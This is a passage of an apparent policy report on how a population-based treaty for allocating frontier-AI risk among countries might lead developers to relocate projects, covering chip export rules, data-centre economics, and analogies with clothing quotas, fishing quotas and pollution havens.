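States with too few units to host a project alone might be able to host one by combining their shares. Japan has 14.7 units and Singapore 0.7, so together they could host one project. Egypt, with 14.5, and the Emirates could also host one together. The European Union, with about 450 million people, would have some 54 units and room for three projects, although no member could host one alone. The six Gulf monarchies would still have too few, because their combined population of roughly 60 million gives them only about 7 units.

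Pooling would do more for Japan and Europe than for the hubs. Japan needs only 0.3 units, which it could get from any country with a little over two million people, so Singapore would have little bargaining power. Japan would also want the project on its own territory. To host the project, Singapore would have to persuade other governments to give up more than 14 units and let it have the buildings, jobs and control. The Emirates could offer to pay them, but then the pool would be hard to distinguish from the trade in units that the agreement forbids.

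A distributed training run would suit a hub better. If the agreement divided a project's risk units among the host countries by computation, as in the three-country case, the Emirates could do about 9 percent of the work on a 15-unit project without exceeding their share. They would need partners with enough units for the rest, and the model's weights might then be stored in several countries.

The treaty would also have to limit who may pool. The United States and Indonesia together have about 77 units, so a pool between them would let all five American projects stay where they are. If negotiators wanted pooling to help only small states, they could restrict it to those whose own share is less than one project's charge. Even then, the 418 units held by such states could support up to 27 more projects, raising the world's permitted total from 34 to as many as 61. If negotiators had set the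 budget assuming half of it would stay idle, they would have to set it lower.

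## What it would take to move a frontier developer

In the worked example, the United States has five 15-unit projects but room for only two, and India could take the other three. The developers of those three would move only if moving was worth more than it cost and they had no better way to deal with the shortage of units.

### When moving pays

Let $V$ be the value of the project to its developer if it starts on time. Stopping would free staff and chips for other work, such as answering customers' queries, so $V$ counts only what the project earns beyond that. Let $M$ be the extra cost of carrying out the project abroad, $D$ the value lost through delay, and $q$ the probability that the home government blocks the move after the developer has paid for it. Moving is then better than giving up the project if

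$$V > M + D + q(V-D).$$

The last term is the legal risk, which is the chance of a block times the value that the developer would then lose.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the project is worth $20 billion, moving costs $3 billion, the delay costs $8 billion and the chance of a block is one in four. The legal risk comes to $3 billion, which brings the total cost to $14 billion, so moving leaves the developer $6 billion better off than stopping.

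The developer might still stay at home. If a safer version of the project fits within the American share and keeps 70 percent of the value, it is worth $14 billion, more than twice as much as the move. In the worked example, cutting each project's risk from 15 units to 8 would let all five stay, using 40 of the 42 units. How much value the projects would lose depends on where the risk comes from. Better protection against theft would cost money and slow the engineers down, but if reducing the risk required a much smaller model, it might no longer be worth building.

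One developer can't solve the problem alone, because if it cuts its project to 8 units and the other four stay at 15, the total is still 68. The American government would have to ration its 42 units, perhaps by auctioning them to developers, which a ban on trade between states would still allow. Each departure would make it easier for the others to stay. If one project left, the other four could use 10.5 units each, and if two left, the other three could use 14 each. Cutting three projects from 15 units to 14 is surely easier than moving one of them to another continent, so the shortage would probably cause at most two projects to leave.

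If the agreement let states trade units, the developer would rather buy 15 of them for any total below $14 billion than move. It could also lobby the United States to leave the agreement. Ignoring the cost of the campaign, lobbying is better than moving if it has more than a 30 percent chance of success. The developer can build the safer version in the meantime. Lobbyists could cite China's eleven places as a reason to leave.

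### Where a data centre is worth building

The cost of moving and the length of the delay depend on the country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model, published by the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026, that estimates what the same 100 MW AI data centre would be worth in ten countries: the United States, Canada, the United Arab Emirates, India, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Finland, France and Germany. The model covers equipment, construction, electricity, staff, taxes, the time to start operating, and revenue over twelve years. Its data come from public sources, equity research and interviews with people in the industry. Much of the relevant information is confidential, so the general patterns are more reliable than any single figure.

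The main finding is that speed matters more than cheap power. An American data centre of this size is worth about $10 billion over its life cycle, and a one-year delay cuts that value by about 5.5 percent.

| Change to a 100 MW data centre in the United States | Value lost, $ million |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| Three-month delay | 178 |
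| Moderate tariff on servers | 172 |

At full capacity, such a data centre initially earns nearly $200 million a month, and electricity costs less than 5 percent of revenue under the model's basic assumptions. Computing equipment makes up about four-fifths of the initial investment and costs much the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour make little difference.

The Emirates rank first, 3.5 percent ahead of the United States. Finland and Canada come next, and India is fifth. The estimated time from approval to running chips is 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, which comes last. The order could easily change. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, just behind India, while building a year faster would lift India to second. The ranking leaves out the recent war between the United States and Iran. In the model's scenario of a prolonged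 war, the Emirates fall to sixth.

Most of this ranking is irrelevant to a developer that is short of risk units. Of the ten countries, only the United States and India have a share large enough for even one 15-unit project. The model doesn't cover Indonesia, Nigeria or any other populous state with an unused risk share.

A one-year delay is enough to put the United States behind India, so India's disadvantage without the delay must be less than about 5.5 percent of the data centre's value. A developer would accept that loss if the alternative were to abandon the project.

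But the model probably understates the cost to a frontier developer, which needs a site much larger than 100 MW. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a one-year delay at a 1,000 MW site costs more than $5 billion. The estimate also leaves out customers the developer may lose to rivals that release a better AI model first.

### Chips and American export rules

A developer with a site in India would still need chips, and the American government can control where they go. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the rules, which also apply to many chips made in Taiwan because the "foreign direct product rule" covers certain foreign goods that depend on American technology. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest changes, that rule still applies to advanced chips bound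 for any country.

Since 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, on the grounds that chips sent there are more likely than usual to be diverted. Ryan Fedasiuk, a policy researcher, explains in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that the four Asian countries had become hubs for chips on their way to China, or for computing power that Chinese developers rent.

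Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, although Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says they must report every month. An American developer could therefore equip a data centre in Indonesia, but it would lose the exemption if it moved its headquarters to Jakarta.

India is not among the five countries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), licences are also required for the Emirates, except for approved companies, and for countries in three older groups, D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS removed India from D:4 years ago as part of a wider agreement between the American and Indian governments. An American developer could probably send chips to India or Nigeria without a licence. Nigeria isn't one of the five either, and it isn't on Katten's list of countries under an American arms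 embargo.

The November rule lets the Commerce Secretary add any country to its list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. If three frontier projects began moving to India, the Commerce Secretary could add India before the first chips arrived.

The rule also covers remote use. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence before it supplies a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly 760 H100 chips. A court might not uphold this requirement. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was outside its rules, and that it had supported a bill to give it power over such rentals. Even if BIS lost in court, it would keep its much firmer authority over chip shipments.

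### Power, staff and model weights

Connecting to the electricity grid is the biggest obstacle for most data centre builders. Phillips-Robins and colleagues quote an estimate that a typical transmission line between Indian states takes 30 to 36 months to complete, not counting land disputes that "routinely add years". Colt, a data centre company, opened a 100 MW site in Mumbai six years after buying the land. OpenAI had the first 147 MW of its campus in Abilene, Texas, running in thirteen months, though the two periods may not start at the same stage. Fedasiuk also thinks India's main limits are its grid and its physical ability to host the computers.

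A developer can avoid the queue and save a year or more by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines. But the electricity costs more, and the method works better for a few hundred megawatts than for the thousand or so that a frontier site may need. Large turbines take two to three years or longer to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, says it has sold out through 2028.

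The cost of moving people is harder to estimate. Under the territory rule, many engineers could stay in California and work remotely on the computers in India, as long as they kept no copy of the weights. The people who maintain the hardware would have to be in India, along with enough technical staff to answer inspectors' questions.

Staff who keep their American citizenship would still be subject to American law. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how controls introduced in October 2022 forced American toolmakers to withdraw their engineers from China's advanced chip factories, while foreign competitors had to withdraw only those with American passports. Washington could apply similar controls to a training run abroad.

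One problem is whether the developer may take its existing model weights and code out of the United States. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of unpublished model weights. BIS never enforced it, and according to Holland & Knight, the November rule removed the control. For now, a developer probably doesn't need a licence to export a file merely because it contains a frontier model's weights.

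The other problem is keeping the weights safe once they arrive. With no copy left in California, the developer would have to trust one new site and its local contractors to keep out foreign spies, and trust the Indian government not to demand the weights. The developer would want a backup in another country, but then India could no longer stop the project for good, so the relocation would be in name only.

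### Whether Washington would let a developer go

More basically, the American government might not allow any of this. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily stop a company from leaving and probably would. It considers a company that wants to escape American control completely. Such a company could not keep renting from American cloud providers, because Washington could order them to cut it off. It would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property.

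The president can stop the chips from leaving by changing the export rules, since carrying controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells them. For money and intellectual property, the president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the government freeze assets and block transactions involving a foreign interest if the president finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Neither step needs a vote in Congress, and violators can go to prison. A court has ruled against President Trump's tariffs, but Redwood Research considers that case different because tariffs are taxes, whereas here the president would use the act to prohibit transactions.

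The company couldn't leave in secret either. Smugglers often move chips a few thousand at a time, but a frontier developer would need to move millions. Hundreds or thousands of employees would also know about the plan. If the company started again abroad, it would lose its American data centres, its investors and any bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States. The US government could also press chip manufacturers not to supply it. Redwood Research expects political support for such measures even if the company moved gradually, or to an ally. It concludes that companies can't credibly use the threat of leaving to prevent regulation.

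Critics reply that Washington has been lenient about AI hardware. It has let American companies build data centres in the Middle East, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences to export certain chips to China. Redwood Research answers that chip sales bring profits to American companies and that the government can restrict those sales later, while a company that has left is hard to bring back. The November rule supports the point about later restrictions, because BIS tightened its controls only ten months after loosening them.

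Another objection, from Redwood Research, is that moving a company's intellectual property would be illegal. This is too strong now that BIS has removed the specific control on model weights. The president would have to issue a new order to make moving them illegal. That would be easy if the government knew about the move in advance, but an order couldn't bring back weights that had already left the country.

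Critics also point out that a company could move its headquarters to Europe and keep renting American data centres. It would still be exposed to American pressure, as Redwood Research says, and under the territory rule it would gain no risk units.

The most relevant objection is that, over two years or more, the location of today's chips matters less than where developers install the next ones. A company that builds its new data centres abroad doesn't have to move its old ones. Redwood Research expects a backlash against gradual moves too, and cites the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have made American cloud companies keep at least half their computing power at home. But that rule has since been dropped, and American companies are planning large sites abroad.

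Some critics accept the conclusion for a different reason. They doubt that any country outside the United States, China and the European Union is both rich enough to support a frontier company and independent enough to protect it from Washington. But a developer that only needs risk units doesn't need that protection. It could remain an American company with American investors and carry out one project in India.

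The Redwood argument applies only partly to an agreement on risk shares. If the United States had signed the agreement, it would have to stop the three surplus projects, let them move, or leave the agreement. Letting an American company run its project in India would keep the profits and much of the legal authority in American hands. Stopping the project would lose the profits, and leaving the agreement would end its limits on China.

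India would gain the power to shut down an American frontier project, and a president who regards leadership in AI as a matter of national security might not accept that. Relocation therefore needs an American government that is committed enough to the agreement to send projects abroad, yet relaxed enough about the technology to let another country control them. That combination seems possible but fairly unlikely.

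### Companies, training runs and new data centres

Moving a whole company is the least plausible kind of relocation. The territory rule doesn't reward it. It would matter under the home-state rule, but Redwood Research's argument is most convincing in that case, because the company would have to put itself beyond American control.

A training run is much easier to move than a developer if a suitable data centre already exists. Fedasiuk says that, according to the White House, the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand, which didn't require Moonshot to become a Thai company.

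But training abroad would not by itself solve the American shortage. If training and testing create two-fifths of a project's risk, as in the earlier Nigerian case, moving them shifts 6 of the project's 15 units abroad and leaves 9 at home for internal use. Five such projects would still need 45 units, but the United States has 42.

The most plausible route is to build new data centres abroad and use them for whole projects that haven't started yet. The developer doesn't have to move anything it already has, and it can spread the cost over several years. Existing frontier AI operations may be hard to move, as in the most polluting industries, which tend to be the least mobile once they have built their plants. However, the developer would have to decide long before it knew whether the agreement would last, so it must be able to recover the cost of the computers by serving customers if the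 agreement ended.

India is the best candidate. It has room for eleven projects and probably needs no chip licences, and by the model's estimate, building there would lose only a few percent more value. If developers won approval for sites in 2027 and the grid connections arrived on time, whole projects could start there in about 2030. Moving a training run there sooner would require a frontier-size site that India doesn't yet appear to have.

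Indonesia is a possible but less likely destination. It has room for two projects, and American developers can use the exemption from chip licences. But Washington can withdraw the exemption at its discretion, and BIS already suspects that chips sent to Indonesia end up serving Chinese companies. A developer choosing between the two countries would need a strong local reason to prefer Indonesia, such as a site with power ready.

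China's eleven places are of little use to American developers, and Chinese developers don't need to leave China to get units. When they train abroad, as Moonshot did, they do so for access to chips.

Nigeria is the least likely of the four to host an American project this decade, even though the export rules probably allow it. Its growing risk share will probably be large enough for two projects before the country has enough power for one. The national grid usually delivers only around 5,000 MW, so a 1,000 MW site would need about a fifth of that. Nigeria has plenty of natural gas for on-site generation, but the developer would face the same wait for turbines as everyone else.

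## Clothing and fishing firms that moved to use other countries' quotas

A developer that built in India to use India's risk units would be doing what clothing and fishing companies have done. In the late 1970s, a South Korean company arranged for shirts to be made in Bangladesh because South Korea had reached its export quota and Bangladesh did not yet have one. In the 1980s, Spanish-owned companies registered boats in Britain so that they could catch part of the British fish quota. Governments didn't set either kind of quota by population, but both cases are examples of quota hopping, which means moving or re-registering a business to use another country's quota.

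### How the clothing quotas worked

From 1974, rich countries limited clothing imports from poorer ones under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement (MFA) to protect jobs in their own factories. A successor agreement phased out the limits between 1995 and the end of 2004. The UN trade and development body's study *TNCs and the Removal of Textiles and Clothing Quotas* (UNCTAD, 2005) explains that each importing country set a separate quota for each exporter and each type of product. The United States, for example, would limit how many women's wool sweaters it accepted from Hong Kong in a given year. By 1981, such agreements covered 80 percent of American textile and clothing imports.

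Countries negotiated the quotas, and a country that exported very little might not be subject to one. It could then sell as much as it could make until an importing country noticed.

Hamilton (1990), in *Textiles Trade and the Developing Countries*, reports that at Indian auctions in early 1989, quota for exporting clothes to the United States cost as much as a 32 percent tariff would have. Manufacturers in Hong Kong could buy quota from each other fairly freely, but they couldn't buy another country's quota and use it for clothes made in Hong Kong. Similarly, a developer that bought risk units at one country's auction couldn't use them for development in another country.

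Because the quotas limited quantity, a manufacturer that had reached its limit could earn more only by selling more expensive clothes. According to UNCTAD, East Asian producers did this and sent the production of cheaper clothes to countries with unused quota. The United States would have a similar reason to use its 42 risk units on the most valuable projects and let the others go abroad.

### How the work reached Bangladesh

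South Korea had reached its American quota by the time Daewoo, one of its largest textile producers, became interested in Bangladesh, according to WGBH's *Nixon and Kimchi* (2013). In July 1978, Daewoo signed a five-year agreement with Desh Garments, a new Bangladeshi company. According to Fakhruzzaman's *Four Decades in the Global Apparel Value Chain* (2025), Daewoo agreed to train Desh's staff, help it buy and install machinery, and sell the clothes abroad, in return for 3 percent of Desh's sales as a royalty and 5 percent as a commission.

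Desh's founder, not Daewoo, paid for the factory, which cost $1.3 million and had 600 workers and a capacity of 5 million garments a year, according to The Daily Star's *Desh Garments*. Foreign customers ordered from Daewoo, Desh shipped the clothes directly to those customers, and Daewoo paid Desh. The Korean company thus used Bangladesh's free access to the American market while keeping control of the customers.

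Desh sent 130 new employees to Daewoo's plant in Pusan, where they spent six to eight months learning everything from sewing to international marketing. Within a few years, nearly all had left Desh. Mottaleb and Sonobe (2011) found in *An Inquiry into the Rapid Growth of the Garment Industry in Bangladesh* that some opened their own factories, while many became traders who connected other people's factories with foreign buyers. The traders let people with money but no experience start exporting. Other East Asian companies followed Daewoo into Bangladesh, and the industry grew very fast.

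| Financial year | Factories | Jobs, millions | Exports, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–84 | 134 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 1991–92 | 1,163 | 0.58 | 1.18 |
| 1999–2000 | 3,200 | 1.6 | 4.35 |
| 2004–05 | 4,107 | 2.1 | 5.17 |
| 2007–08 | 4,740 | 2.5 | 10.7 |

Bangladesh faced no quotas until 1986, when importing countries responded to its growth by limiting its exports too. By most accounts, the quotas helped Bangladesh. They were more generous than India's and Sri Lanka's, and they protected it from stronger competitors.

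Unused quota was not enough by itself to attract an industry. East Asian companies also moved work to Sri Lanka, but CUTS's *Case Study Garments Industry Srilanka* argues that they would not have done so without a government that welcomed foreign investment. Sri Lanka had quota available from the mid-1970s, but its garment industry took off only after economic reforms. One chapter in Hamilton's book finds that, as a group, the newer and unrestricted exporters gained only marginally from the limits on their established rivals, though Bangladesh did unusually well.

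### Rules of origin

A shirt may be sewn in Bangladesh from Chinese cloth made with Indian cotton. Rules of origin assign it to one country, and under the Multi Fibre Arrangement (MFA) they determined whose quota it used. A charging rule would similarly determine whose risk share an AI project used, and would raise the same kind of dispute that rules of origin caused about which stage of the work should count.

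Until July 1996, the United States usually assigned a garment to the country where workers cut the fabric, so a manufacturer could cut in Hong Kong, sew in China and use Hong Kong's quota. After that, under the Uruguay Round Agreements Act, it generally assigned garments to the country of assembly, so the same garment counted against China's quota. An AI agreement could cause similar disruption if it first charged projects to the country where pretraining took place and later to the country where reinforcement learning took place.

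Rules of origin also determined which exporters could avoid quotas and tariffs entirely. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement, Mexican clothes entered the United States freely if they were made from North American yarn and fabric. Caribbean countries generally had to use American fabric. Pickles (2012) says in *Economic and social upgrading in apparel global value chains* that yarn and fabric makers in rich countries had supported such restrictions to protect their own sales. According to UNCTAD, the restrictions gave the Dominican Republic's clothing industry less reason to develop its own textile mills.

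From 2000, the African Growth and Opportunity Act applied a looser rule, which let the poorest African members of the scheme use fabric from anywhere. American clothing imports from Kenya, Lesotho, Madagascar, Mauritius and South Africa rose by 66 percent between 1999 and 2001, while European imports from those countries rose by 6 percent. The fabric rule wasn't the only cause of the American increase, because the act also removed tariffs. Taiwanese companies came to dominate Lesotho's clothing industry, which depended heavily on a trade rule that Congress could change.

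### Which hosts kept the industry

The importing countries had ten years to remove their quotas, and they left the most restrictive ones until the last day. On 1 January 2005, they lifted limits on product categories that had made up 49 percent of their imports in 1990. Retailers could now buy as much as they liked from any country.

Bangladesh's garment exports doubled in three years. By 2019 they had reached $39 billion, and the industry employed 3.26 million people. Bangladesh is now the world's second-largest clothing exporter, after China. Many economists had expected it to suffer because it was far from its customers, had poor ports and roads, and grew no cotton. UNCTAD wrote in May 2005 that most studies predicted losses there.

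Low wages are part of the explanation. Mottaleb and Sonobe note that a factory worker in Dhaka earned less than half as much as one in the Philippines, where the industry was shrinking. But Turkey's industry grew about as fast as Bangladesh's despite much higher wages. Local ownership probably mattered too. By the time the quotas ended, Bangladeshis owned about 95 percent of the country's garment factories outside its special export zones, so they had less reason to leave when the quota advantage disappeared.

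The Maldives had the opposite experience. Foreign investors, mostly Sri Lankan, owned its entire clothing industry and had come for the quota. The last factory closed in early 2005, according to a US diplomatic cable republished by Scoop, a New Zealand news site. Clothing had made up 32 percent of exports in 2003, according to an earlier cable on Scoop. Yet only about 240 Maldivians lost their jobs, because the factories had imported all their materials and most of their workers. The government's main loss was rent on the land, worth about 4 percent of its revenue.

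Most other hosts fell in between. Pickles reports that Cambodia and Vietnam gained market share after the quotas ended, while Kenya, Lesotho and Mexico lost it. Mauritius also lost market share but sold its clothing at higher prices. In Sri Lanka, at least 15 factories closed and more than 3,000 workers lost their jobs within a year, according to an Oxfam report described in The Sunday Times' *No seasonal cheer for MFA-hit garment workers*. Few of the workers received compensation.

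The Maldives is the more worrying comparison for a country that hopes to host a frontier project. If India hosted only an American developer's computers, it could lose much of the income when the agreement ended. To build its own industry as Bangladesh did, India would need its engineers to learn how to build frontier models and then start their own companies. The developer would try hard to prevent that. Other governments might too, because the spread of this knowledge could make dangerous models harder to control.

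### Working conditions and Rana Plaza

The industry's growth gave millions of poor women paid jobs, often their first, but wages were low and the work was sometimes dangerous. Pickles found that employment in Bangladesh's garment industry rose after the quotas ended, but real wages fell. Foreign retailers, worried about their reputations, required their suppliers to follow codes of conduct on safety and child labour. Mottaleb and Sonobe say that Bangladeshi manufacturers invested heavily in equipment to comply.

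The codes did not prevent the worst disaster in the industry's history, the collapse of Rana Plaza on 24 April 2013. The eight-storey building near Dhaka housed several garment factories, and its collapse killed more than 1,100 people. The owner had added floors without proper permission. Large cracks had appeared the day before, but factory managers ordered their workers back inside. Many foreign retailers then signed a legally binding accord that sent independent engineers to inspect more than a thousand factories.

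There is no good reason to blame the quotas for the collapse, which came eight years after they ended. But governments had also set the quotas without asking whether an exporting country could inspect its buildings. A formula that divides AI risk by population would have the same gap, and inspectors who arrived after a catastrophe would be too late. (Whether companies move *because* regulation is weak is a separate question, on which the evidence comes mostly from polluting industries.)

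### Spanish-owned boats and the British fish quota

Clothing companies moved work to other countries, while fishing companies mostly just re-registered their boats, which could go on fishing in the same waters under a new flag.

In 1983, the European Community began dividing its permitted catch of each main fish stock among its member states. Each catch counted against the quota of the state whose flag the boat flew. According to *Economic Link* (2020), a consultation paper from Defra, the British fisheries ministry, a considerable number of foreign-based boats then joined the British register. Their owners bought fishing licences, and the quota that went with them, from existing British holders. Much of this quota was therefore already in use. The flag rule let foreign owners buy part of Britain's quota without any government agreeing to sell it. An AI agreement that forbade trade in units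 could face the same problem if a developer could buy a local company that already had permission to use some.

Britain couldn't change the European charging rule, so it tried to restrict who could benefit from it. From January 1986, it required boats fishing against its quotas to have a "real economic link" with the country. Under the main test, described in the European Court of Justice's *Report for the Hearing delivered in Case C-216/87* (1989), a boat had to either land and sell half its catch in Britain or visit a British port at least four times every six months. Other conditions covered the crew's nationality, residence and social security payments.

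In May 1987, the ministry sent 29 letters revoking licences. Jaderow and other British-registered companies with mainly Spanish owners had already gone to court together. They argued that a British flag, a British company and British taxes were a sufficient link to Britain. The British government replied that if registration were sufficient, dividing quotas among states would become meaningless.

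The court decided the *Jaderow* case in December 1989, largely in Britain's favour. It held that a state could require a boat to have a real economic link to it, if the link concerned the boat's fishing and the communities that depended on fishing. The state could require the boat to operate from ports in that state, but not to start every trip from one. In a related case, *Agegate*, the court rejected the requirement that most of the crew live in Britain.

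Parliament had meanwhile passed a much stricter law, the Merchant Shipping Act 1988, which required British fishing boats to be, as a minister put it in Hansard (1990), "mainly owned, managed and controlled by people resident in Britain". If a company owned a boat, British citizens living in the country had to hold at least three-quarters of the company's shares and make up at least three-quarters of its directors. Factortame and other companies with Spanish owners or managers challenged the act. In 1991, the court ruled that the conditions on owners' nationality and residence violated the owners' right to set up businesses in other member states. But it allowed Britain to require that a boat's operations be directed and controlled from within the country.

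That last requirement is the most useful precedent for an AI agreement. A host state could require the people who direct a project to work on its territory, whoever owns the company. The rest of the *Factortame* ruling has little force outside Europe. No comparable treaty gives American companies a right to set up in India, so India could demand Indian ownership.

### The economic link condition

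Britain added a new economic link condition to its fishing licences in 1999. As Defra described the English version in October 2020, it applied to boats over 10 metres long that landed more than two tonnes of quota fish a year. For each boat, the licence holder had to meet one of four tests or an acceptable combination of them: land at least half the boat's quota catch in Britain, hire at least half its crew from people living there, do at least half its normal spending in British coastal areas, or prove a link in some other way, usually by giving some quota to smaller boats.

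All but about 30 of 3,000 English boats met the landing test. Some of those 30 must have been very large, because between 2017 and 2019 English boats landed quota fish worth £89 million a year in Britain and £80 million a year abroad. Most of the 30 gave up quota instead of meeting the test, and the government estimated that small boats could use only about half of it. In 2019, for instance, small boats had nearly 65 tonnes of North Sea turbot and brill available, including 26 tonnes of donated quota, and left 37 tonnes uncaught.

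After Britain left the European Union, Defra proposed making foreign owners contribute more instead of trying again to exclude them. From January 2022, it wanted English boats to land 70 percent of their quota catch in Britain or give up quota equal to 30 percent of the shortfall. A boat that caught 800 tonnes and landed 120 in Britain would be 440 tonnes short and would have to give up as much as 132 tonnes of quota. Defra also proposed dropping the tests for crew and spending, because they brought fewer benefits.

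These tests measure what the host country gains. A developer could pass a similar test in India by hiring local staff, paying taxes and lending some of its chips to Indian universities. A government that mainly wanted investment might be satisfied, even if a copy of the weights in California made the relocation nominal.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The most obvious difference is that frontier AI development costs far more to move. Desh's factory cost $1.3 million, and re-registering a boat costs far less than building one. The Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi should cost several thousand times as much as Desh's factory, even after adjusting for inflation. A clothing company could try a new country and leave if the quotas changed, but a frontier developer has to commit years in advance, so it would want much firmer guarantees that the charging rule would last.

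The clothing precedent is good evidence that companies will cross borders for quota when their governments allow it, but the US government might not let AI developers do so. South Korea, by contrast, had little reason to stop Daewoo from teaching Bangladeshis to sew shirts, and it could expect Daewoo to bring home the profits.

Clothing quotas also limited trade rather than harm. An extra shirt from Bangladesh might cost an American factory a sale, but it did not endanger anyone in a third country. Fish quotas are closer to a risk budget because they protect a stock that several countries share. But a government that discovers overfishing can usually cut next year's quota and let the fish recover, while one that learns too late that it hosted an unsafe frontier project might be unable to correct the mistake.

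## What the evidence on pollution havens shows

The clothing companies that moved to Bangladesh went there for quota. A developer that leaves the United States because it lacks risk units might also want a government that would supervise it less strictly. Economists have looked for that motive since the early 1990s, mostly in polluting industries.

### The effect and the hypothesis

The debate began with the North American Free Trade Agreement, which put factories in the United States and Canada into direct competition with those in Mexico, where environmental rules were laxer. Critics predicted that dirty industries would move to Mexico. *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* (Taylor, 2004) separates two claims that researchers have often confused since then.

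The pollution haven effect means that stricter environmental rules in one place shift some polluting production elsewhere. The pollution haven hypothesis is the stronger claim that, once trade is free, differences in rules determine where polluting industry locates. The effect can easily exist even if the hypothesis is false. Suppose strict rules add 2 percent to a steelmaker's costs at home, while unreliable electricity would add 10 percent abroad. The steelmaker will lose some sales to foreign rivals because of the rules, but it won't move abroad.

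Taylor breaks the pollution haven hypothesis into a chain of steps. A country's income and resources influence how strict its rules are, because richer people usually want a cleaner environment. The rules raise production costs, especially in dirty industries. Those costs influence what the country exports and where companies invest. Trade and investment change pollution, prices and incomes in both countries, and the new incomes feed back into the rules. The hypothesis fails if any link is too weak, for instance if the rules barely affect costs or companies can't respond to them.

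In the original model, which Taylor published with Brian Copeland in 1994, a rich North and a poor South differ only in the skills of their people. Free trade moves dirty production to the South, and the world's pollution rises because its dirtiest industries end up under its weakest standards. The result is clear because the model leaves out every other reason for trade. The model also assumes that both governments set sensible rules for their own people, so both countries gain. If a government instead weakens its rules to compete for industry, economists call it environmental dumping. The equivalent for AI would be a host state that relaxed its oversight to win a project.

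### American imports and the cost of pollution control

For a long time, economists had trouble finding even the effect. Ederington, Levinson and Minier, in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, tested several explanations for this using 382 American manufacturing industries from 1978 to 1992. They estimated

$$M_{it}=a_i+a_t+b_1E_{it}+b_2\tau_{it}+\gamma F_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $M_{it}$ is the net imports of industry $i$'s goods in year $t$ (imports minus exports), as a fraction of the industry's American shipments. $E_{it}$ is the industry's spending on pollution control as a fraction of its spending on materials, $\tau_{it}$ is the average tariff, and $F_{it}$ is its use of skills and capital. The terms $a_i$ and $a_t$ account for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in a given year, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is what remains unexplained. The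 coefficient $b_1$ therefore shows whether net imports rose more in industries where pollution control became more expensive.

On average, they hardly did. But the average concealed large differences between trading partners and between industries.

| Trade or industries | Rise in net imports for a 1 percent rise in control costs |
|---|---|
| All trade | 0.04 percent (not statistically significant) |
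| Trade with countries outside the OECD | 0.2 percent |
| Least mobile industries | 0.04 percent |
| Industries of median mobility | 0.2 percent |
| Most mobile industries | 0.32 percent |

Most OECD countries are rich, and their standards were probably similar to American ones. When Ederington and colleagues grouped countries by a ranking of environmental standards instead of by OECD membership, the effect on trade with low-standard countries was still positive but no longer statistically significant. There is therefore stronger evidence that production went to poorer countries than that it went to places with weak rules.

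They measured mobility by the cost of transporting an industry's products, the value of its buildings and other structures relative to its sales, and the tendency of its companies to cluster. Buildings mattered most and were the only measure that remained significant when the equation included all three.

The dirtiest industries spend the most on pollution control, but if anything they responded less than others, because they were also the least mobile. Cement, for example, is expensive to transport and needs a costly plant. The usual explanation for weak results had been that pollution control costs too little to matter (it averaged about 1 percent of spending on materials), but these estimates point to immobility instead.

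Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, argue that earlier researchers also measured the effect badly. One problem is that a country's other advantages can hide it. Canada probably has an advantage in natural resource industries, which tend to be dirty, and Mexico in labour-intensive ones, which tend to be cleaner. Trade data from a single point in time can therefore make it look as if Americans buy their dirty goods from Canada, the neighbour with stricter rules.

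Another problem is that researchers seldom know how foreign rules have changed. If Mexico tightens its rules, some dirty production returns to the United States. That raises average control costs in the American sector just as its imports fall, which looks like the opposite of a pollution haven effect. The last problem comes from grouping different industries into one sector. When strict rules drive the dirtiest industries abroad, cleaner ones remain, so the sector's average control cost rises less than the rules would suggest. Average costs can therefore understate how strict regulation is in the sectors where it has moved the most production.

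Levinson and Taylor followed about 130 American sectors from 1977 to 1986 and compared changes in their trade with Mexico and Canada, to remove the effect of lasting national advantages. To address the other problems, they predicted each sector's pollution control costs from conditions in the states where it was concentrated in 1977, such as residents' incomes and the pollution from other sectors. These conditions should affect how strictly a state regulates, and should affect the sector's foreign trade only through that regulation.

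With this method, a 1 percent rise in control costs increases net imports from Mexico by 0.4 percent and from Canada by 0.6 percent. In the average sector, this effect accounts for about a tenth of the growth in trade over the period. By a rougher calculation, regulation raised net imports in the 20 sectors whose costs rose most by an amount equal to about a quarter of the growth in trade with Mexico and half of the growth with Canada. The predictors fail a standard statistical test of their validity, so the exact figures are doubtful, but the effect is positive in every alternative version the paper lists.

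The Canadian result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding of no effect on trade with OECD countries, though Levinson co-wrote both papers. The different methods may explain the difference, or Canada may be a special case because it is so close. If proximity is the reason, strict rules at home can push production to a nearby country that isn't a pollution haven.

### Battery recycling in Mexico

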